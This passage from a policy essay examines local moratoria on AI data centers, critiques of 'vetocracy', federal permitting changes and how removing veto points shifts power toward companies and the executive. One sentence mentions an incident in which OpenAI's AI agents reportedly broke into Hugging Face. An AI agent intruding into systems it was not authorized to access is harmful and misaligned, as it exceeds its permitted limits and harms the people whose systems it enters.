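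Masley thinks the fights could make good AI rules less likely. He imagines one candidate who wants strict regulation of AI companies and another who wants to ban data centers, and suspects that voters would see the second as tougher on AI. A politician who backs a moratorium gets credit for acting, and the next one to propose rules for frontier models seems to be offering an unnecessary second AI bill. He also thinks a restriction on new buildings would mostly make AI slower and more expensive for the public, while companies kept training more powerful models. And it might push companies to scatter their computers among smaller sites, which would make frontier training harder for governments to find. (He agrees with the economist Alex Tabarrok that the backlash also harms an open society.)

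His worry about crowding out is plausible, but the evidence so far is mixed. Hawley backs a moratorium and has also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. After the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither seems to think that opposing data centers is enough. But Lau and colleagues found no settled plan for AI legislation among the incoming Democrats, who were still arguing about whether to create a special committee, while several data center bills were ready. That might be crowding out, or it might only be that rules about electricity are much easier to write than rules about AI models.

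Masley says he is unsure of his view and would be proved wrong if the outcome were a national moratorium with strict export controls to stop China from catching up, which he thinks might be good policy. The Sanders bill combines a moratorium with export controls, but its controls would apply to any country without similar AI laws. Masley therefore disagrees with Taylor and Levin partly about whether local fights are building support for such a law or using up the public's interest before one can pass.

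A state could test this sooner than Congress could, because a legislature that controls data center permits can usually also regulate the companies that use the data centers. New Mexico's lawmakers meet for 60 days from January 2027. They could require AI companies that want to use data centers in the state to submit their models for outside testing, a requirement no county could easily impose. Oracle and OpenAI have already invested heavily in Jupiter, so the state may have more leverage than most towns do.

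## The charge that veto points serve incumbents

A state such as New Mexico can bargain with Oracle only because somebody there can say no. Critics argue that vetoes mostly serve incumbents, the people and companies that already hold an advantage, such as homeowners in comfortable suburbs, organized lobbies and firms that built before the rules tightened. If the critics are right, a veto over data centers gives power to a different privileged group instead of spreading it out.

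### The case against vetocracy

In a 2016 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Fukuyama applied the term "vetocracy" mainly to Washington, where many parts of the political system can block what the rest want to do. He thought this did little harm while the two parties overlapped enough to compromise, but that polarization and the growth of interest groups had changed that. Rinehart (2024), in *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, quotes the interview and extends the idea to local permits, agencies and lawsuits. He distinguishes vetoes from ordinary regulations such as noise limits, which govern conduct and which people can judge on their merits. A veto lets a rival business, a neighbor or a slow office stop a useful project altogether.

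Several writers have since made the case from the center-left. Fukuyama, in *An Abundance Reading List*, summarizes their books and endorses most of what they say. Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance* (2025) argues that progressives created many of the barriers that now defeat their own goals. The main example is housing, where permitting and zoning rules kept supply from growing in California, New York and Washington State, so a schoolteacher can't afford to live in San Francisco. Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* (2025) describes a "Hamiltonian" progressive tradition that trusts government to do good and a "Jeffersonian" one that distrusts it and wants to spread power among citizens, and argues that the Jeffersonians went too far.

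Nicholas Bagley, who advised Michigan's governor Gretchen Whitmer, argues in "The Procedure Fetish" (2019) that strict procedures can make it easier for special interests to capture government. The article is aimed at lawyers, who tend to assume that hearings, studies and lawsuits prevent capture and make government legitimate. Bagley argues that strict procedures do both less well than lawyers think.

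These writers combine three claims, and the evidence for them differs a lot:

- Vetoes make building slower and more expensive.
- Better-off people use vetoes the most.
- Established companies profit from them.

The claim about speed is the easiest to support. Fukuyama says a new transmission line takes nearly ten years. But delay alone doesn't show who gains power. In *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, Schrager calls moratoria a form of friction that reduces economic growth, but also says a state's control over AI is largely an illusion, because another state will build what it refuses. The second point weakens the first, because if the projects move to another state, the country loses little growth.

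### Who speaks at zoning hearings

Massachusetts requires public boards to keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston record speakers' names and addresses. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2018), in *Who Participates in Local Government*, used the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns from 2015 to 2017. They collected every comment on proposals for more than one unit of housing and matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file.

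| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average age | 59 | 51 |
| Years registered at current address | 17 | 12 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Share of elections voted in, 2010–2016 | 50% | 27% |

Speakers opposed the housing in 63% of comments and supported it in about 15%. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same towns chose to keep a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. The researchers think many people like affordable housing in general but dislike particular buildings. Neighbors bear the traffic and construction noise, while the benefit of slightly lower rents is spread across the region, partly among people who don't live in the town yet.

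The voter file has no data on income or race, so the study doesn't directly show that speakers were well off. Its closest evidence is a check of property records for the 85 speakers in one town, Arlington, where renters were 39% of residents but only 22% of speakers. Data for Progress' *Neighborhood Defenders and the Capture of Land Use Politics* reports that in Lawrence, which is 80% Latino, only one of 42 speakers had a Latino surname. Yoder's (2020) *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics* linked comments at council meetings in California and Texas to property deeds and also found large inequalities.

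A more representative group of speakers might not have changed the result. Age and sex predicted who came to speak, but Einstein and colleagues found that neither predicted whether a speaker opposed the project.

### Who comments on federal rules

Federal agencies run a similar process for regulations. They publish a draft, take written comments from anyone, and issue a final rule. In "A Bias Towards Business?" (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters asked for, but not in the direction others asked for. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, appears to be describing the same study when it says that businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. Business comments may have had more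 influence partly because they contained better information, since companies know their own costs.

A second study the think tank cites found that industry sent 81% of the comments on Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution, and public interest groups sent 4%. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* explains that detailed comments matter so much because an agency has to answer them or risk losing in court, and companies can afford to write them.

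The White House can also hold up a rule while its budget office reviews it, which makes the review a true veto point. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. They found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied the office, but found no such effect for public interest groups.

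The privileged participants are older residents at zoning hearings and companies in Washington. A data center developer faces the older residents, but if Congress told an agency to write safety rules for AI models, the AI companies would probably send most of the detailed comments.

### Highways before and after 1970

The interstate highways offer a way to see what public objections cost, because the United States built roughly the same product for more than 30 years. States spent about $8.75 million on each new mile between 1956 and 1969, and about $25 million by the 1980s, both in 2016 dollars, according to Brooks and Liscow, in *Can America Reduce Highway Spending*. The economists tested explanations in a companion paper, *Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2021). Wages and material prices hardly moved. The states had not simply left the hardest terrain until last, at least as far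 as the researchers could measure it. Rising incomes and house prices accounted statistically for about half the increase, or roughly $8 million a mile, and growing land-use litigation for about a quarter. (These shares may overlap.)

Before 1970, income had no statistically significant relationship with cost. Afterwards the relationship was five times stronger. Brooks and Liscow connect this to the rise of "citizen voice", meaning the social movements, laws and court rulings of the late 1960s and early 1970s that gave people more ways to influence government directly. Richer people may just have wanted better roads, but they presumably wanted quiet before 1970 too, so the timing fits their having gained a way to insist on it. Brooks and Liscow call the evidence suggestive. Their spending data cover whole states, so the data don't show which neighborhoods got the expensive designs. Wiebe's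 *Infrastructure costs* (2025), a replication using the original code, found the results robust.

Satisfying objections to a highway also cost states unusually little. The federal government paid 90% of the cost, so a state that added a $1 million sound barrier to satisfy a suburb paid only $100,000. When a town asks a data center developer for a sound barrier, the developer pays for it and has a reason to refuse if it costs too much.

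### Whether data center opponents fit the pattern

Unlike the Massachusetts speakers, the opponents of data centers have most of the public on their side. In a July 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed having an AI data center where they live. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed. In November, voters favored limits in 40 of the 41 local measures. A handful of unusually motivated residents could have packed a hearing in Saline Township or Lysander, but they could not have produced those poll and ballot results.

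Data center opponents also live in different places from the people *Abundance* complains about, in areas like rural Ohio rather than San Francisco. Garofalo and Adelson's *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* counts about 100 local moratoria by June 2026, clustered in Michigan, Ohio, Indiana, North Carolina, Tennessee and Georgia, all of which voted for Trump in 2024. Rural Ohioans have been voting against data centers that the president they chose wants to build.

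It is harder to judge whether richer places are more likely to refuse data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, usually has the highest household income in the country, yet it allowed data centers by right until 2025. Tucson is poorer than the average American city, and its council refused to supply water to Project Blue. But xAI put its first Memphis data center near Boxtown, a mostly Black, low-income neighborhood, and ran gas turbines there without permits. That suggests poorer places may find it harder to enforce the rules, even if they are just as likely to object. A few cases can't settle the question. That would require comparing places that refused data centers with similar places that approved them, and the tallies of moratoria don't record residents' incomes.

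Refusing a project does take resources. Wilmington's petitioners needed 1,122 signatures, Saline Township would have needed lawyers to keep fighting, and most successful environmental plaintiffs are established organizations. The critics are probably right that well-off people are better at using vetoes. For data centers, though, that would mean poor towns refuse too few projects, which is a reason to help them with legal costs rather than take the veto away from everyone.

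Some people do lose when a town refuses, and they may not come to the hearing. A farmer who wants to sell loses a buyer willing to pay ten times the usual price. A village that is losing its power plant, like Perry in Ohio, gives up a possible new source of tax revenue. Even so, Perry's voters backed stricter terms for developers by 87%.

### How scarcity could help the largest companies

Rinehart gives examples of businesses that used vetoes against their rivals. In San Francisco, a restaurant called Gyro Xpress forced a public hearing on a permit for Flying Falafel, which wanted to open in a vacant shop nearby, and the city blocked the permit. Another applicant gave up on opening a dessert shop after 22 months because the owners of an ice cream business half a block away kept the public review going.

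Neighbors, environmental groups and officials, not rival cloud companies, have led the fights over data centers. But a company that already owns data centers can gain from a refusal it had no part in, because a shortage makes its data centers more valuable.

Suppose the market has 100 units of computing capacity, each of which rents for $10 million a year. An established company owns 60 of them and wants to add 10. A newcomer owns none and also wants to add 10. Every new unit lowers the rent on all units by $50,000, and costs its owner $5 million a year to build and run. (The running costs of the old units are the same whatever happens, so they can be left out.)

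| What happens | Rent per unit | Established company earns | Newcomer earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both build | $9 million | $580 million | $40 million |
| A moratorium stops both | $10 million | $600 million | Nothing |
| A town refuses only the established company | $9.5 million | $570 million | $45 million |

The established company does best under a moratorium that stops everybody, because the rent on its 60 old units stays high, and worst when a town refuses only that company. Scattered refusals can therefore weaken a dominant company, while a general halt protects it. This is awkward for campaigners, because they need a general halt to stop a company from moving elsewhere.

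The result depends on how much the company already owns. With 30 units instead of 60, it would earn $310 million if both built and $300 million under the moratorium, so it would rather build. The break-even point is 40 units, but it would be 15 if each new unit lowered the rent by twice as much. Epoch AI estimates that five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing, an average of about 14% each, so an average hyperscaler could prefer either building or the moratorium.

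Proposing many sites also helps a company. A newcomer with one proposed site gets nothing if the town refuses, while a company with ten will almost always get some approved.

The evidence that any of this has happened is thin:

- **Cloud prices.** Rents should rise more after large refusals than growing demand and chip costs can explain. The critics don't offer such a comparison, and it would be hard to make while demand is growing so fast.
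- **Site premiums.** The company that wanted the Huddlestons' farm offered eight to ten times the price of farmland. But that shows what builders will pay for a suitable site, not what a refusal adds, and the money would have gone to the farmers. A better test would compare land that already has zoning and a grid connection with similar land that has neither, before and after a refusal nearby.
- **Market shares.** The five hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Most projects were still getting permission then, so spending is a likelier explanation than refusals.

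The companies also don't behave as if they expect to gain. AI-related shares fell after the November elections, partly from fear of new restrictions, and campaigners say the industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1. Neither is conclusive, since chip makers lose from a halt whoever owns the existing data centers, and a company may dislike a local ban that lets its rivals build elsewhere. Garofalo and Adelson support moratoria although their organization, the American Economic Liberties Project, exists to fight monopolies. As another option, they point to Ohio, Oregon and Arizona, which have stopped giving new data centers certain tax breaks. That raises the cost of building without stopping anyone who can pay it, so it would spare established companies' existing sites and probably hurt newcomers with less cash.

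### The vetoes that protect AI companies

Vetoes favor whoever prefers the outcome when no agreement is reached. If a council deadlocks over a rezoning, the neighbors benefit because the farmland stays farmland. A deadlock in Congress over an AI law mostly benefits AI companies, which can go on releasing models without federal approval.

Tsebelis's result, that an extra veto can narrow the range of possible changes but never widen it, applies to both. A bill to regulate AI models has to pass the House, win 60 votes in the Senate and get past the president, and the companies need to stop it at only one of these stages. The Sanders bill shows how high that barrier is, since overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and Democrats will hold only 56 seats in the new Senate.

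Pennsylvania shows the same thing at state level. Governor Josh Shapiro wrote standards for data centers covering power supply, labor and community benefits, and the state House voted 134–68 in June 2026 to put them into law. Depp reports that the Senate did not act. Its inaction spared developers a binding law, but Shapiro got around it in August with an executive order, which did not need the Senate's agreement.

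Legislative vetoes don't always help the industry. Senate Democrats used the 60-vote rule in September to block a weak bill on grid costs, and a stronger version became law in December. But the law also sped up approvals, so the industry got something in return.

Fukuyama's original complaint was about Congress, and Klein has written that Washington is full of building proposals that never pass. Anyone who takes the complaint seriously should want to make it easier to regulate AI as well as to build data centers. If a government removes only the local vetoes, companies can build more freely while a deadlocked legislature still protects them from regulation. That reform would favor AI companies more than the current system does, and it is easier to pass than one that does both, because well-funded companies want it.

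### Tabarrok and the open access order

Tabarrok (2026), in *Data Centers and the Open Access Order*, objects to the idea that building a data center should be a collective decision. He argues that a builder buys land from a willing seller, contracts for electricity, hires workers who want the job, and obeys the same laws as everyone else. Society doesn't ask what the land and power are for, he says, and if the builder follows the rules, it is nobody else's business.

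He appeals to *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) by Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast, which describes most societies in history as limited access orders. In these societies, a ruling coalition reserves valuable activities, such as trading, owning land or forming a company, for its own members. The resulting profits give powerful people a reason not to fight one another, but what anyone may do depends on who they are and whom they know. In an open access order, anyone who meets impersonal conditions can start a business or a political party, so newcomers keep competing away the advantages of established businesses and parties.

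For data centers, the worry is that case-by-case approval brings back a system in which permission depends on who the applicant is. Under Pennsylvania's executive order, for example, a developer that accepts a consent order written for its project can get quicker permits and keep a state tax exemption, while one that declines faces slower review, according to the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group that opposes the policy. Large companies with lawyers and access to the governor are best placed to negotiate such a deal. People worried about concentrated AI power have good reason to dislike this arrangement, because it makes companies and officials depend on each other's favors.

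But North, Wallis and Weingast distinguish impersonal rules from personal ones, not private decisions from collective ones. Urbana's 7.5 MW limit is a collective decision that applies to every company in the same way. Saline Township's settlement, which let one developer build on land still zoned for farming, was much more personal. By their standard, a flat cap is better than a negotiated approval, although Tabarrok would still object that the cap singles out one use of land.

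Some sellers in these deals are unwilling, because a utility can condemn a farmer's land for the line that supplies the campus. Many projects also depend on public tax breaks. The Blaze's *The data center mob wants your property rights too* (2026), which is on Tabarrok's side, accepts part of this. It argues that governments should neither punish nor subsidize data centers, that courts should compensate anyone the centers harm, and that opponents should buy the land themselves. The developer near Maysville assembled more than 2,000 acres. At the $48,000 an acre it offered Delsia Bare, that land would cost about $96 million, or $32,000 for each resident of a township of 3,000. Requiring opponents to buy the land gives control of the site to whoever has the most money, which in this market is usually a hyperscaler.

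In this theory, open political competition also helps keep the economy open, because excluded groups can organize and change the rules. Residents who form a group, collect signatures and win a vote are using this political access. If a few AI companies became so powerful that nobody could organize effectively against them, the social order would be closed again, even if every plot of land had changed hands voluntarily.

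### Replies to the abundance argument

The AI Now Institute calls the abundance agenda a convenient tool for large AI firms, which use it to justify their demands for energy and public subsidies. The institute notes that Klein and Thompson want to build clean energy, while AI companies' data centers use up the renewable power available. It fears that the agenda will help people who want to burn more coal and gas, and that public investment will lock in the dominance of the leading AI companies.

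An argument can be right even if a company finds it useful, and faster permits for apartment blocks have little to do with AI. The point about lock-in is stronger. When the leading companies have far more money than anyone else, making it easier to build mostly helps them build. Their share of computing has grown without any general removal of local vetoes. Showing that vetoes restrict supply therefore isn't enough to show that they entrench the largest companies, because abundant supply has been entrenching them too.

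A second reply is that the veto points arose as a check on incumbents. Paul Sabin's *Public Citizens*, also on Fukuyama's list, traces much of the litigation to Ralph Nader, who believed that car makers, drug companies and oil firms had captured the agencies meant to regulate them. Lawyers he inspired no longer trusted the agencies and sued them. The essay *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Klein with the similar view that vetoes were a response to city planners such as Robert Moses, who bulldozed poor neighborhoods without asking. It adds that officials keep creating vetoes because the public blames them for harmful projects but never notices the good ones they failed to approve. It suggests that removing vetoes would probably bring back some of the abuses.

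Fukuyama calls permitting reform necessary but says the state also has to become better at doing things. He recommends Jennifer Pahlka's *Recoding America*, which describes civil servants whose careers depend on following complicated rules rather than on whether a program works. He also cites the political scientist Bruce Cain, who argues that powerful groups often capture hearings and referendums. Fukuyama still thinks modern government needs public participation.

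His largest worry is political. In a paper with Beatriz Magaloni and Chris Dann, he argues that democracies weaken partly because they fail to deliver results such as safety, growth and infrastructure. If vetoes stop governments from delivering, they could help a would-be strongman who promises to sweep them aside, and such a leader would concentrate power far more than any zoning reform would. The argument is weaker for data centers than for housing or trains, because voters have mostly asked for fewer data centers. A government that built them anyway would also fail to deliver what people wanted.

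His point about state capacity applies more directly. Mississippi's regulator accepted that 200,000-pound gas turbines were "mobile" because they sat on trailers. If New Mexico required outside tests of AI models as a condition of building there, it would need officials who could tell a good test from a bad one, and it would have to compete with the companies to hire them.

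## What happens to power when veto points are removed

When a government takes away a town's veto, the decision passes to someone else, who may be a federal land manager, a cabinet secretary, a minister or the company itself, depending on how the veto is removed.

### Building on federal land

Local zoning generally doesn't bind federal land, so a developer that fails to get a city's approval can look for a federal site nearby. Townsite Solar 2, which belongs to a Houston hedge fund, proposed a data center on city land in Boulder City, Nevada. In May 2026 the city's planning commission recommended rejecting it, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Voters rejected data centers. Washington should listen*. The company withdrew its application and asked to build the data center on adjacent federal land, where it already had the Bureau of Land Management's permission to build a solar plant.

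In June the Bureau of Land Management agreed to plans for a data center in Boulder City without a new environmental study. It reasoned that a data center was "essentially like" a solar plant, according to KTNV's *Interior Department pauses BLM's plans for proposed Boulder City data center*. The city attorney said nobody had consulted the city.

Boulder City, several residents and environmental groups appealed the bureau's approval of a data center on public land to the Interior Board of Land Appeals. In September the board stopped construction because it judged that the opponents would probably win. Judge David Gunter wrote that the public interest in building data centers quickly did not outweigh a thorough and open review, according to KUNC's *In Nevada, a data center planned on public land is temporarily halted* (2026). The next month the bureau withdrew its approval to reconsider the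 project. In November nearly 71% of Boulder City's voters refused to open about 14,000 acres of city land to data centers, as Heath reports in *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*, but the vote doesn't bind the bureau.

The right to a proper study stopped the project when the city's refusal had not. But the board and the bureau both belong to the Interior Department, and the Interior Secretary can overrule the board. KTNV's *First data center proposed on US public land sparks a small-town fight* reports that an anonymous bureau employee called the new review "lip service" and expected the project to be approved eventually.

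The city and state keep some power. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest, though it assumed that the state could not decide how the land was used. Boulder City officials also say the data center would rely on the city's utilities and emergency services. If so, the city could withhold them. But Townsite says it would bring its own power and use no drinking water for cooling, according to KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules*.

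The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, counts at least 17 applications for data centers on the bureau's land, in six states. The environmental group NRDC puts the number of proposals on public land at more than 35. The Energy Department has also picked four of its own sites, including the Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Panel Halts What Would Be First Data Center on Public Lands*. This route could undercut local refusals across much of Nevada, where the federal government owns 80% of the land, but would matter far less in Ohio, where it owns very little.

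### Exempting projects from federal review

President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), changes who decides within the federal government and how much they must study before deciding. It contains nothing about state or local zoning, so a county can still refuse a rezoning.

The order counts any AI data center that needs more than 100 MW as a "Qualifying Project". It also covers component projects, which build or supply what those data centers depend on, such as power lines, gas turbines and chips. A component project qualifies if it adds more than 100 MW of load, has a sponsor that has committed at least $500 million, or protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can each designate other component projects at their discretion.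 They can't designate a 50 MW data center, but a $300 million power line for a large campus could qualify if one of them chose to designate it.

Qualifying projects may receive federal loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy their output. Federal aid can normally trigger an environmental study, but the order has agencies presume that it doesn't when the aid covers less than half of a project's cost. For a campus costing $31.2 billion, the estimate for Abilene, the presumption would apply to aid of up to just under $15.6 billion. The order also tells agencies to create new categories of project that need no detailed study.

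On federal land, the order requires the Interior and Energy departments to consult industry before offering sites, and then the Commerce Department about which companies should get them. It has no matching requirement to consult the people who live nearby. (Other laws may still require that.)

### The permitting law of December 2026

The largest change came from the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which passed the Senate 62–33 on November 19, 2026, and the House 249–176 on December 1. Trump signed it on December 3. The law weakens checks on federal decisions related to data centers, such as permits for filling wetlands, laying pipelines and using public land. *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a lawyers' commentary in The Legal 500 on the bill before the Senate amended it, says that whether a data center gets built would still depend on community support and on state and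 local permits.

It moves power away from several groups at once:

- **Judges and the people who sue.** Opponents have 150 days to bring certain challenges, and the law limits what a court can order if they win, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*. NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* reads one section as preventing judges from halting a project on public land even if officials skipped the environmental study completely.
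- **Future administrations.** Agencies will find it hard to revoke or change a permit once it is in effect.
- **States and tribes.** The law narrows their power to attach water-quality conditions to federal permits. It also lets the federal energy regulator FERC approve more interstate power lines when states don't act.

NRDC, which opposed the bill, says a judge stopped construction in the Nevada case, but the Interior Department's own appeals board did so. NRDC also says the law protects permits that officials issued illegally, while Contractor lists fraud and violations of law among the exceptions. Courts will probably have to decide how wide those exceptions are. Former energy secretary Jennifer Granholm says late changes restored important state authority over water, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*.

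If NRDC is right about the limits on courts, a neighbor could sue over a missing study and win, but construction could continue while officials wrote the study. Her right to sue would give her much less leverage, because most of that leverage came from the threat of delay.

Developers, meanwhile, may have gained a right to sue. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, *‘Permitting Reform’ Is a Giveaway to Data Centers and Fossil Fuels*, a company can sue for "disparate treatment" if an agency denies it a permit that the agency has granted to similar projects. If so, each approval by a friendly administration makes it harder for the next administration to refuse similar projects.

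Eleven House Republicans voted against the permitting overhaul, mostly over property rights, and some feared that companies would use the law to take private land, according to Lott (2026), in *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over*. Clay Higgins of Louisiana proposed an amendment to prevent this, but it never got a vote. In the Senate, Oregon's two Democrats failed to get a vote on banning data centers from public land.

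In exchange for the faster permits, Congress made data centers pay more for the grid. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimates that they will contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than under the old policy (Utah Public Radio, *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms*, 2026). The extra money averages $3.5 billion a year, about half of one percent of what American companies are spending on data centers in 2026. The industry badly wanted the faster permits, so Congress could have asked for conditions on AI as well, but none of the published accounts of the law describes any.

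Another bill, the Protect American AI Act, would stop courts from cancelling federal permits for data centers when an environmental study is deficient, and would give opponents only 90 days to sue, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8037 (119th) Bill Overview*. The bill will expire with this Congress, and BAAJA already does part of what it proposed.

### What the White House framework reserves to zoning

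The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress adopt a national standard that would displace many state AI laws. The standard would leave others in place, including "State zoning laws, including state authorities, to determine the placement of AI infrastructure." On zoning, this contradicts critics of the Trump administration's AI policy, who often say that it overrides local consent.

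But the White House framework also asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all. Under the framework, New Mexico could still refuse Oracle's campus because of its pipeline or water use, but it probably could not require outside testing of AI models as a condition of building in the state. The framework also opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Local officials could still veto projects, but they would lose the main way to use those vetoes to influence AI.

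The protection for zoning also protects states, and a legislature can take zoning power away from its own towns. The White House only made recommendations, so all of this depends on Congress, which has been reluctant so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* traces the framework to an executive order that December directing the president's advisers to draft a uniform federal policy.

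Industry would also like federal preemption of state permitting rules. At an event covered in *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026), Giulia McHenry of AT&T called for federal rules that supersede conflicting state ones, so that developers know in advance what to file and when to expect an answer. A Commerce Department adviser at the event discussed only guidance that states could choose to adopt.

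### Zones, national consent and emergency orders

Britain has gone further than the United States in moving data center approval from local to national government. WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026) explains that since January 2026, a data center of national significance can get consent from the national government instead of the local planning authority. The government has also created AI Growth Zones, where it helps developers with planning and power. If the national route had existed earlier, the Iver developer might never have had to ask Buckinghamshire Council, but it would still have faced the courts, where its opponents won.

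Emergency powers can remove a veto without anyone having to apply. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order a power plant to run for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025 Secretary Chris Wright used it to keep a Michigan coal plant open days before its owner planned to close it, and he renewed the order in August and November. The order overrode a decision that the owner and state regulators had already made, though it wasn't about a data center. A president who called AI computing an emergency could try to use the same authority to supply data centers with electricity.

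| Way of removing or weakening the veto | Who decides afterward | What local opponents keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal land | The Interior or Energy Department | A right to a study, state environmental rules, control of city services |
| Exemption under Executive Order 14318 | Federal agencies, with four secretaries able to pick projects | Zoning on private land |
| BAAJA's limits on lawsuits | Federal agencies, with less risk that a court will stop them | Zoning, and a short time to sue |
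| Preemption of state AI laws (proposed) | Congress and existing federal agencies | Zoning, without conditions about AI |
| Britain's national route | A minister | A chance to object, and the courts |
| Emergency orders | The Energy Secretary | A lawsuit after the order takes effect |

Companies gain from all six, because each gives them a faster answer or a friendlier decision-maker. But most of the formal power goes to the executive. That matters because a group trying to concentrate power through AI might be in government.

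### The case for speed

The best argument for removing vetoes is that keeping them could also lead to concentrated power. If an authoritarian government reached very capable AI first and used it to outgrow or intimidate everyone else, a county's right to refuse a rezoning would protect nobody. China can add generating capacity faster than the United States can. By official figures, it added more than 400 GW in 2024, against about 50 GW in America.

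Local refusals can also push computing abroad, to places where the public has even less say. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, an absolute monarchy. If an American town's refusal sends a project there, the town avoids the noise, but the computers then depend on the ruling family's goodwill.

The strength of this argument depends on how close the race is. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers had about 14 times as much AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 as all Chinese companies together. If both sides would otherwise triple their capacity in a year, but refusals blocked a tenth of the planned American additions and none of that capacity moved elsewhere, the lead would fall to about 13 to 1. That loss is small because China is mainly held back by chips at present. It would matter more if China learned to make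 good chips in quantity, since the main limits would then be power and buildings, which China is best at providing.

Supporters also argue that fast-tracking a site lets the public ask for something in return. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed Special Compute Zones, where the federal government would speed up permits and power for very large AI clusters and the companies would accept strict security in return. Security matters because a trained model is a set of files, and a foreign government that stole them would have the model without building a data center.

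A national government can strike a better bargain over AI than any town can, because its citizens get the whole benefit when a company makes its models safer, and because it can offer land, electricity and fast approval.

President Biden tried a bargain of this kind in his order of January 14, 2025, which also offered federal land for AI data centers but required companies to meet security standards and help the government evaluate the risks of models they developed there. That is the closest anyone has come to attaching a term about AI to a site. Because Biden had set these conditions by executive order alone, Trump could revoke them with his own order, and he did so six months later, before any data center had opened under them.

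The last part of the case is that more data centers make computing cheaper, so more people and small companies can use AI, and capability spreads beyond the firms that can afford it when it is scarce. Supporters of BAAJA make a similar claim about electricity. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that BAAJA will lower electricity prices by 3–5% and save a household $50–78 a year by 2040. These benefits are real, and they go to people who never attend a zoning hearing. But paying less for a model gives a customer no more say over how the company trains it or who else gets to use it.

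### The case against

AI Now's *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that talk of a race with China has let AI companies present their commercial interests as the nation's, first to avoid regulation and then to win public support for building. The July 2025 order illustrates this concern, because under it the same government can lend to a company, promise to buy its output, choose it for a federal site and decide its permits. A government so invested in a company has less reason to regulate it, and the company has less reason to refuse the government's requests.

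The xAI case, in which the Justice Department sided with the company against the NAACP, is an example of this. Special Compute Zones could have the same problem. A president negotiating alone with a handful of companies might ask for secure models or for models that help him watch his opponents.

Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities objects more plainly that "the number one thing is cutting out communities." He expects the administration to use the next two years to issue permits for drilling, mining and data centers on public land. He accepts that BAAJA has useful provisions on transmission.

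### China's data centers

In February 2022 China launched a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing to move data processing from the crowded coast, where most users live, to inland regions with cheaper land and power. The central government named eight national hubs and ten data center clusters within them. No town council or group of neighbors could hold up the plan as Tucson's council or Prince William's homeowners could.

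China built quickly, and by June 2024 the hubs held about 1.95 million server racks after 43.5 billion yuan ($6.1 billion) of direct investment, according to officials quoted by Reuters. About 63% of the racks were in use, which left more than 700,000 idle. In July 2025 Reuters reported industry estimates that data centers ran at only 20–30% of capacity, though that figure covers other facilities and probably measures use differently.

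China's racks sat idle because local governments subsidized construction to get growth and investors built for demand that hadn't arrived, not because no one could veto the projects. American companies spend mostly their own investors' money and have more reason to check who will use a data center. Still, the Chinese record weakens the claim that removing local objections is enough to win an AI race, since much of what China built did little computing.

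The absence of local vetoes didn't make Chinese technology companies powerful, because the central government kept the power to refuse them and uses it. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest initial public offering in history. When idle data centers became embarrassing, Beijing reviewed projects across the country and tightened the conditions for new ones. The central government alone holds this veto over AI companies, and anyone who fears a government taking control through AI should find that more worrying than a company that can build where it likes.

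### Whether removed checks come back

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government takes new powers in a war or depression and afterward gives up many of them, but not all, so each crisis leaves it larger than it would otherwise have been. He called this a ratchet. One reason is that the people who gained from the new powers defend them, and another is that a dormant law can be useful later. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to stop commerce with Germany, and in 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country. Some defenders of fast-tracking say that the checks can return once the race is won, but Higgs's account suggests that they usually return only in part.

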